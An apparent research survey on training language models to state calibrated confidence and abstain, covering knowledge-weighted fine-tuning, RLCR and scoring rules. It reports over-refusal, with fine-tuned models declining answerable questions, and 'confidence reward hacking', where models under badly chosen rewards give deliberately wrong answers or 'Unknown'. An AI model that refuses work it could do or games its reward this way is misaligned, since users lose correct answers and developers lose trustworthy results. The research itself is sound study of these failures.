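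The researchers asked Llama 3.2-3B, a small base model, each question five times. Each prompt contained three worked examples, drawn afresh every time. A second model, Gemma 3 12B, compared the answers with the reference answer. In a check on 1,000 or fewer sampled responses, it agreed with a human grader about 93% of the time, while looking for an exact match agreed only 63% to 71% of the time. The knowledge score $k$ is the fraction of the five answers that are right, and it determines the example's weight:

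$$w = \frac{5k + 1}{6}$$

Training multiplies the usual penalty on the target's tokens by $w$. A question has a weight of 1 if the model always answers it correctly, 1/2 if it does so in two of five tries, and 1/6 if it never does. Unfamiliar facts therefore influence training much less than familiar ones.

Every target contains the reference answer. If the knowledge score is zero, the target ends with an extra token that means "I don't know". This applied to 48% of questions in HaluEval (general questions), 67% in MedQA (medical exam questions) and 14% in SciQ (science questions). The trained model writes an answer first and can then add the token as a warning. On HaluEval, the model attached the token to 11% of its right answers when the token came after the answer, and to 27% when it came before. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that a model predicts errors better when it can assess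 the answer as well as the question.

The main baseline was *R-Tuning*, adapted to use the same token. The last column follows from the other three.

| Test set and method | Accuracy | Right answers with a warning | Wrong answers with a warning | Share right when there is no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, *R-Tuning* | 30.3% | 50.2% | 89.5% | 67% |
| HaluEval, knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 11.4% | 56.1% | 46% |
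| MedQA, *R-Tuning* | 19.7% | 75.3% | 89.6% | 37% |
| MedQA, knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 21.6% | 51.1% | 27% |
| SciQ, *R-Tuning* | 64.6% | 44.4% | 73.7% | 79% |
| SciQ, knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 3.7% | 22.2% | 67% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reached 31.0%, 20.4% and 62.7% accuracy, so the new method lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. It also put far fewer warnings on right answers than the baseline did. But it missed many more errors, and its answers without a warning were less likely to be right.

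The researchers' main score strongly favors their method, at 11.3 against 2.7 on HaluEval. It is

$$\int_0^1 (C + \alpha B)(C - \alpha A)\,d\alpha$$

where $A$ is the share of responses that are right but have a warning, $B$ is the share that are wrong and have one, and $C$ is the share that are right without one. Because $C$ appears in both factors, the score mostly rewards leaving right answers alone. If we instead treat the warning as a two-level confidence figure, the new method's AUROC is 0.72 on HaluEval, against 0.70 for the baseline. It is 0.65 against 0.57 on MedQA, but 0.59 against 0.65 on SciQ. So the method separates right from wrong better on two of the three sets, and much of the rest of the difference is that it gives fewer warnings.

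The weighting reduces unnecessary warnings. With equal weights and the same targets, warnings on right answers roughly doubled, to 22% on HaluEval and 42% on MedQA. But every example with a warning has a weight of only 1/6, so the weighting probably makes warnings rarer on wrong answers too.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal also appears in models from other groups. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models can use retrieved documents, tested three models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, with 3 billion parameters, correctly abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% before fine-tuning. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones and got 52% of those right, compared with 50% for the original model on its own attempts. The original model correctly answered 43% of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned one refused, not far below its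 49% on all answerable questions. Fine-tuning made the model refuse far more often, but not much better at choosing which questions to refuse.

Unreliable labels may be one cause. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, point out that a lucky guess or a formatting error can put a question on the wrong side of the threshold. They trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations, whether the model would answer correctly, then fine-tuned only on the quarter of questions where the probe was most certain. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, their combined score for answering and abstaining rose from 75.0 with *R-Tuning*'s labels to 77.6. Keeping only questions with ten right or ten wrong sampled answers gave 76.2, so repeated sampling alone produced nearly half of this gain.

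An and colleagues also varied the mix of training targets. More "I don't know" targets reduced both wrong and right answers, and they conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate over-refusal and hallucination at the same time.

### Labels from another model

If labels should match what the model knows, labels made for another model should work less well. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models of the same size. Its truthful rate fell from 74.8% with its own labels to 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's. With Baichuan's labels, 36% of its responses were refusals to answer questions it knew.

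This supports making new labels for each model, but the borrowed datasets also contained more "I don't know" targets, which must account for some of the extra refusals. A fairer test would have kept the number of these targets the same and changed only which questions they were attached to, as Kang and colleagues did with their randomly placed targets.

Making labels for every model takes a lot of sampling and requires reference answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) avoids both by using the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of its own answer. The training target was "I'm not sure" when this average was low and the model's own answer when it was high. Across six models with one to eight billion parameters, there was no detectable difference between the results of this method and those of training on correctness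 labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate among answered questions fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, compared with 14.9% for correctness labels, though the model answered only 38% of the questions. Labels based on log-probability can't flag confident errors, and training on them teaches the model to repeat those errors.

### Ignorance or topic?

A model can also learn to refuse questions of a certain kind, whether or not it knows the answers. Yang and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions about who wrote scientific papers from 2023, which the models couldn't have known. The version that stated confidence as a percentage refused 87% of them, but only 5% of 1,000 easy questions on other subjects. A model that had learned to refuse any question about who wrote a paper would show the same pattern. Questions about who wrote famous older papers would have been a better control.

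Question format also matters. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the model trained on one example per sampled answer had a prudence score of only 9.5%. Adding 284 MMLU questions to its training data raised this to 79%, but it then refused 45% of the questions it had previously got right. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models sometimes choose an "Unknown" option because the prompt offers one, even when they can answer.

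Tests of transfer give mixed results. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on TriviaQA with standard known and unknown labels and tested them on Natural Questions. Llama 2 answered 29% of the questions correctly before training, and 37% of those it chose to answer afterward. For Llama 3, both figures were 40%. It could have done as well by refusing questions at random, although fine-tuning may also have damaged some of its knowledge.

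*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) partly addresses the worry about topics. It trained a model on a mathematics problem with one necessary sentence missing, and the model became more likely to abstain on other unanswerable problems. Training on the same problem with only that sentence restored did not have this effect, so the topic alone can't explain it. However, a missing premise is visible in the question itself, unlike a gap in the model's knowledge.

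Training a model to warn when it lacks a fact doesn't necessarily teach it to recognize questions that nobody can answer. On SelfAware, which includes such questions, the knowledge-weighted model attached its warning to 42% of the answerable questions and only 16% of the unanswerable ones.

### Labels that go out of date

Fine-tuning changes the model, so the labels may no longer fit by the end of training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on questions it already answered well, then checked the others. On MMLU, scores rose for 69% of the questions that had started below 0.5, but the score was the probability of the correct option, so even a tiny increase counted. On TriviaQA, where the score was the share of right answers, only about 12% improved.

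Their remedy is to leave out unknown questions on which the model's answers are improving. On MMLU, this raised the share of Llama 3's answers that were correct from 75% with standard labels to 77%. Their full method, which also selects questions by how consistent the model's answers are, reached 85%. However, it refused 37% of the questions, compared with 15% for the model trained on standard labels, even though they present it as a cure for over-refusal. It also gave fewer correct answers overall.

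Longer training doesn't always make a model less accurate. When Gekhman and colleagues kept training their model with "I don't know" targets until it had fully learned its data, its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall. When they used the true answers as targets instead, it fell by about four percentage points.

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to accept. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, the component accepted 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, while a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence accepted 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. The component also beat the filter on Natural Questions, but abstaining from every question would have scored higher under the penalty the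 researchers set for mistakes.

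## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

Labels go out of date because developers make them before training starts. Reinforcement learning avoids this by grading answers that the current version of the model has just written, so nobody has to estimate the model's success rate in advance. The model writes an answer and a confidence figure, a program grades the answer, and the reward depends on the grade and the confidence figure. Developers have to choose the reward carefully, because some plausible rewards teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

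### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a stated probability $q$ with what happened. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. So stating the true probability is the best policy, which makes the rule proper.

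Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between $q$ and the outcome, the average penalty is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. With $p = 0.7$, this is 0.42 for a model that states 70% and 0.30 for one that states 100%. A model trained on this penalty would learn to state 100% whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

The log score is log loss applied to stated confidence $q$, so it is also proper. The penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit.

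A proper scoring rule is still a bad reward on its own, because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the lowest average Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem therefore gets an average penalty of 0.21 if it tries and states 30%, but no penalty if it writes nonsense and states 0%. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with either the Brier score or the log score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

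### A reward for being right and knowing it

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a correct answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

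$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest, at $p^2$, when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that its answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Deliberate nonsense earns at most zero, less than any honest attempt with some chance of being right.

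The incentive to improve is weaker on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases.

Damani and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. Suppose the model gives four responses to one question. Two are right, with confidence of 90% and 50%, and receive rewards of 0.99 and 0.75. Two are wrong, with the same confidence levels, and receive −0.81 and −0.25. The average reward is 0.17, so the algorithm makes the two right responses more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, and it pushes hardest against the confident error. As with log loss, over many questions that the model can't tell apart, the total reward is highest when the model's confidence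 equals the fraction it gets right.

### Results for RLCR

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

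| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: ECE | New tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

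Compared with training for correctness only, RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward.

On new tasks, RLCR was better calibrated than the alternatives, but its average error of 0.21 was still large enough that a user who relied on its stated confidence would often be badly misled. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so that its confidence levels added up to more than 100%.

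RLCR wasn't always the best method for separating right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics its AUROC was 0.67, while a second model trained on the same kind of grades reached 0.78. RLCR matched that after brief fine-tuning on 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty, but this version's accuracy on new tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

The prompt has the model analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, so the gains might have come from the extra reasoning. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model and removing it from the RLCR model. Adding it lowered the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score and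 also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### How rewarding only correctness affects confidence

The correctness-trained model in the table probably stated close to 100% confidence on almost every question. It got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its calibration error was 0.37 and its AUROC was at chance, as they would be if it always stated 100%. The base model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93%.

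This explains why the same training seems to help calibration on HotpotQA and hurt it elsewhere. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 percentage points, which brought it closer to the model's very high confidence. On new tasks, accuracy barely changed while confidence went up, so calibration error grew from 0.40 to 0.46. Training on mathematics also raised calibration error on new tasks, from 0.45 to 0.49.

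*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B. Rewarding only correctness reduced the model's calibration error on mathematics from 0.34 to 0.32 but increased it on other tasks from 0.47 to 0.52.

Damani and colleagues asked their correctness-trained model for its confidence only in testing, so its growing certainty was a side effect of training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for correctness. It also argues that the updates that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration, so a combined reward has to trade one for the other. This is compatible with the result that RLCR's reward favors both, because that result describes the best possible model, and conflicts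 can still arise during training. The tradeoff seems small in practice. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RLCR reached 65.3% accuracy on mathematics, slightly more than the 64.2% from rewarding correctness alone.

### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

Adding a point for correctness doesn't make every proper scoring rule safe. Suppose we replace the Brier score in RLCR with the log score, so that a right answer earns $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. A model with a 30% chance of being right, which honestly states 30%, can expect

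$$0.3\,(1 + \ln 0.3) + 0.7 \ln 0.7 \approx -0.31$$

A deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to zero earns about 0, which is better than an honest attempt earns on average whenever the chance of success $p$ is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues call this strategy confidence reward hacking. It can also happen with the Brier score if the score has too much weight. With double weight, an honest attempt earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half.

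They worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. Giving the best answer and stating honest confidence is an optimal policy if the rewards meet three conditions:

1. For every $p$ between 0 and 1, $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$, so a small departure from the true probability gains nothing.
2. As $q$ rises, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises.
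3. At zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so $f(0) \ge g(0)$.

The first two conditions make honest confidence optimal for any given answer. The third keeps the reward from discouraging correct answers. With honest confidence, the expected reward is $pf(p) + (1-p)g(p)$, and by the first condition its slope in $p$ is $f(p) - g(p)$. If $f(0) \ge g(0)$, the second condition ensures that $f(p) \ge g(p)$ for every $p$, so raising the chance of success never lowers the expected reward.

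RLCR only just meets the third condition, since $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are both zero. Giving the Brier score more weight than correctness breaks the condition. For example, doubling its weight lowers $f(0)$ to −1, while $g(0)$ stays at zero. Using the log score instead also breaks it, because $f$ goes to minus infinity as confidence approaches zero.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit such rewards by training an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed and on the easiest part of DeepMath-103K, a set of math problems.

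| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because giving up earns more reward only when success is unlikely. It also means a developer who looks only at overall accuracy could miss the problem.

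Some of the models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This is clearly a fault on DeepMath, where the model stopped solving problems altogether, although it could solve about half of the easy ones when trained for correctness. On the hardest questions it isn't obviously a fault, because many users would prefer "Unknown" to a bad guess.

An unsafe reward doesn't always lead to hacking. On another mathematics set, BigMath, the double Brier score had almost no effect on accuracy. Reducing the log score to about a fifth of its weight also prevented visible hacking. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores met all the conditions for a safe reward but still reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems.

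### From penalties for wrong answers to a scoring rule

Another way to reward good judgment is to let the model abstain and penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $x$. As with the thresholds for refusals, answering then pays when the chance of being right is above $x/(1+x)$. If a user wants an answer only when that chance is at least $t$, the penalty should therefore be

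$$x = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75%, this is 3 points. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating such penalties in the instructions of benchmarks.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model this way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Several of them work at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's owner. The experiments used an open Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The first version, which put a randomly chosen threshold and the matching penalty in each training prompt, failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and it refused too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

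In the second version, the model always answers and states its confidence $q$. For any threshold $t$, a program can then count the answer if $q$ is at least $t$ and treat it as an abstention otherwise. The reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To stop the penalty from growing without limit near $t = 1$, we can multiply the points at each threshold by $2(1-t)$, which doesn't change the best choice at that threshold. A right answer then earns $2(1-t)$ and a wrong one costs $2t$. Averaging gives

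$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2 \quad \text{(right)}, \qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad \text{(wrong)}$$

These are exactly the rewards in RLCR. Wu and colleagues' version also adds a constant at each threshold, but these constants average to zero.

RLCR's reward is therefore the average reward a model would receive for serving users with every level of caution. Other weightings of the thresholds produce other scoring rules, such as a version of the log score with limits on the confidence, which comes from giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues proved that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers. The weighting affects which mistakes a model tends to make. RLCR penalizes confidence 20 points too high as much as confidence 20 points too low, while other safe rewards penalize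 one more than the other. As expected, models trained on those rewards mostly leaned toward the mistake that was penalized less.

Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems, and on the obscure factual questions of SimpleQA. They also tested the critic, a network that their reinforcement learning algorithm uses to predict rewards. When the reward is for correctness, the critic's prediction is an estimate of the chance of success. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

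| Source of confidence | BeyondAIME: accuracy | BeyondAIME: AUROC | BeyondAIME: calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with this reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Critic from correctness-only training | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
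| GPT-5, when asked | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

On mathematics, the small trained model separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer problems. Some of this skill carried over to SimpleQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But its calibration error of 0.46 there means that it still stated roughly 50% confidence on average, when only 5.8% of its answers were correct. As with P(IK), the ranking transferred better than the level of confidence. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that calibration can be learned independently of factual knowledge therefore overstates the SimpleQA result.

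The same researchers also had the model state its confidence in each step of a solution. They had grades only for the final answers, so they used the lowest confidence among the steps as the confidence in the whole solution. To earn a good reward, the model then had to give low confidence to a step that seemed doubtful. This raised the AUROC for spotting wrong steps from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging the individual steps.

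### ConfTuner

*ConfTuner* applies the Brier score without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question once, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. The method then looks at the probability $\pi_i$ that the model gives to each possible confidence figure, from 0% to 100%, and trains it to reduce

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This loss is the average Brier score over all the figures the model might have written. If the model puts 60% of its probability on writing "90%" and 40% on writing "20%", and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.50. The loss is lowest on average when the model always writes the figure closest to its true chance of being right. It doesn't require groups of similar questions, as in CalibratedMath, or repeated answers to the same question.

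Training on 2,000 graded answers to HotpotQA questions took four minutes. Across HotpotQA and four other datasets, Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B's average ECE fell less, from 0.38 to 0.29. A tuned Llama model also estimated GPT-4o's chance of being right, with an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own estimates. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' finding that one model can judge another's answers well.

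### Confidence figures that a model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalize confidence levels that the model expresses during training. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three recent models and found that fewer than 5% came with confidence below 50%. Most came with one of a few high confidence values, even when the answers were wrong.

This slows learning in a way that they make precise. If the model gives a confidence figure $i$ the probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that figure is proportional to

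$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that figure and $\bar u$ is the average over the figures the model might write. Suppose a model has a 30% chance on some kind of question but almost always states 95%. Writing "30%" would earn much more, but if the model writes it once in 1,000 responses, the push toward it is only about a hundredth of what it would be if the model wrote it once in ten. *ConfTuner*'s loss includes the same factor, so in principle it has the same weakness.

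In Wang and colleagues' experiments with RLCR, Qwen3-8B continued to use only a few confidence values throughout training. Its success rate was 39% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easy one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. They report that calibration error fell during training while AUROC did not improve. In their final results, however, AUROC on mathematics was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

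Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's grade. If 60% of the answers are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. This avoids a weakness of CalibratedMath, where right and wrong answers to the same type of question shared a target. The researchers choose examples so that each target appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the examples but learns to reproduce the reasoning only from those with right answers.

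| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On other tasks, fine-tuning alone improved the overall level of confidence but made the ranking worse. Reinforcement learning improved both, and the combination worked best. Fine-tuning first also improved results for four other reinforcement learning methods, but it again requires developers to collect many answers to each question in advance. The targets based on these answers matter less than the ones for refusals, because the later reinforcement learning grades new answers.

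### What changes inside the model

If training works mainly with behavior the model already has, it may also rely on information about correctness already in the network. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for such information after training a model with the same reward as RLCR. With training, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

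At the point where each model writes its confidence, the activations of the original and trained models had a nearly identical overall arrangement in every layer. Training mainly changed how the later layers turned those activations into a confidence figure. The original model gave high confidence for both right and wrong answers, while the trained model gave low confidence for many wrong ones. Training hardly changed the model's predictions for the words of its reasoning.

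Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpens a confidence structure that pretraining had already produced. Their evidence fits this but doesn't prove it, because two sets of activations can have a very similar overall arrangement and still differ in a small feature that matters. Earlier results make the conclusion more believable, such as the probes that could partly predict errors from the activations of untrained models.

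The same researchers also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Under this scoring, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, the model used the marker in 59% of its wrong answers, compared with 38% for the original model. This training changed the later layers much more, so learning to mark uncertainty during reasoning may require something the network didn't already have. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but much of that gain probably came from the model including a final answer line more often, in almost 100% of responses, up from 59%.

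### Only answers that someone can grade

In all these methods, the information about what the model knows comes from the grades, and the scoring rule only ensures that the model earns the most reward by using them honestly. The trained confidence therefore estimates the chance that the grader will mark an answer right. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match, so the model would learn to state lower confidence where its wording is likely to differ from the reference answer's. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that grading errors can distort the trained confidence.

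Most of this work also assumes one answer that is either right or wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, the model might list tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. The reward is the number of listed answers that are correct, minus the average Brier score of their confidence figures. On a medical dataset, the model's lists of three diagnoses contained an average of 0.77 correct ones, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the ordinary model.

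Even this version needs correct answers. Developers can't train on questions without them, such as whether a business plan is sound, so they still depend on what the model learns from other questions transferring to these, as they did with the graded labels of 2022. One alternative is to reward a model according to its own activations, which doesn't require a correct answer for each new question.

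## Training a model to report the spread of its own answers

Measuring how much a model's answers vary doesn't require a reference answer. Several groups have therefore proposed training models to report this spread, so that stated confidence describes the model's own behavior as well as the truth of its answers.

### Faithfulness and calibration

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a woman was born, and it answers 1851 seven times. The reply "1851, and I'm 70% sure" matches the spread of its answers. Such confidence is called faithful, even if she was born in 1852. Calibration instead compares confidence with how often answers are correct. If the answers this model gives seven times in ten are right only 40% of the time, the calibrated figure is 40%. We can check faithfulness for a single answer, but measuring calibration requires answers to many different questions.

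Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the idea into a score. For a response that makes $n$ assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\,\right|$$

Decisiveness, $\text{dec}$, is the probability a reader would assign to the assertion based only on its wording in the response. Confidence, $\text{conf}$, is the share of other sampled answers that don't contradict the assertion. "Hawaii" doesn't contradict "Honolulu", so a model that alternates between them still counts as confident. In the example, the unhedged "She was born in 1851" has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.7, while "I'm 70% sure" scores 1.

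Yona and colleagues argue for faithfulness partly because calibration is useful only if the model can tell which of its answers are right. A model that can't must hedge every answer equally to be calibrated, but it can still report the spread of its answers. If the spread doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones either, though, reporting it won't help a reader decide what to believe.

Their other reason is that calibration can require a model to be dishonest. A model trained on conspiracy theories might repeat a false claim every time. To be calibrated, it would have to write that it was unsure, which would misrepresent its internal state. This argument fits Lin and colleagues' definition of honesty, but most readers would be better off if the model expressed doubt.

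### Measuring the gap

Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on short factual questions, with 20 extra samples per question. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their samples contradicted each other. The researchers grouped answers into ten levels of confidence, averaged the faithfulness score within each level, and then averaged across levels. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 on this measure, and the five models got between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the best result to 0.70, but the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge answers that varied across samples.

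The 0.5 baseline that Yona and colleagues use for hedging that ignores the model's confidence is too low. A model that expressed 50% confidence in everything would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75, although a reader would learn nothing from its hedges. Several later results are close to 0.75.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the measurements to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests for hedging. In their own method, which needs no training, a strong model writes an instruction that describes the answering model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.75. Instructions that included the hedges but didn't mention self-awareness raised it to 0.68 to 0.69, so about two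 thirds of the gain came from ordinary advice on hedging.

Liu and colleagues also report that some methods for improving calibration badly damage faithfulness. With one method, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13. A model with answers at every level of confidence would score at least 0.2, even with the most misleading hedges possible. The drop must therefore partly reflect which confidence levels the model's answers had, so it doesn't show how much the hedging itself got worse.

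A newer version of the score is meant to correct for this. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used it to test more recent models, all of which were given MetaFaith instructions. On average over ten datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61.

### Stated and internal confidence in 2026

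Another way to look for a gap is to compare stated confidence with signals from inside the model. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) did this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using factual and mathematical questions and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the internal signal, they trained a probe to predict, before the model answered, whether its sampled answers would vary more than usual. Across all the test questions, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe was only 0.086, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both rank the questions identically. It rose to 0.83 after they calibrated each signal separately for each model and task. Most of that rise comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, which any signal calibrated this way would pick up.

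Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the models were asked for it. Across three formats, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models stated 90 or more in 87% of responses. Ghosh and colleagues also let the models pass on the same questions, with one point for a right answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. Under this scoring, answering has a positive expected score if the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should always answer. But the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. These models are small and all from one family, so newer ones may be more consistent.

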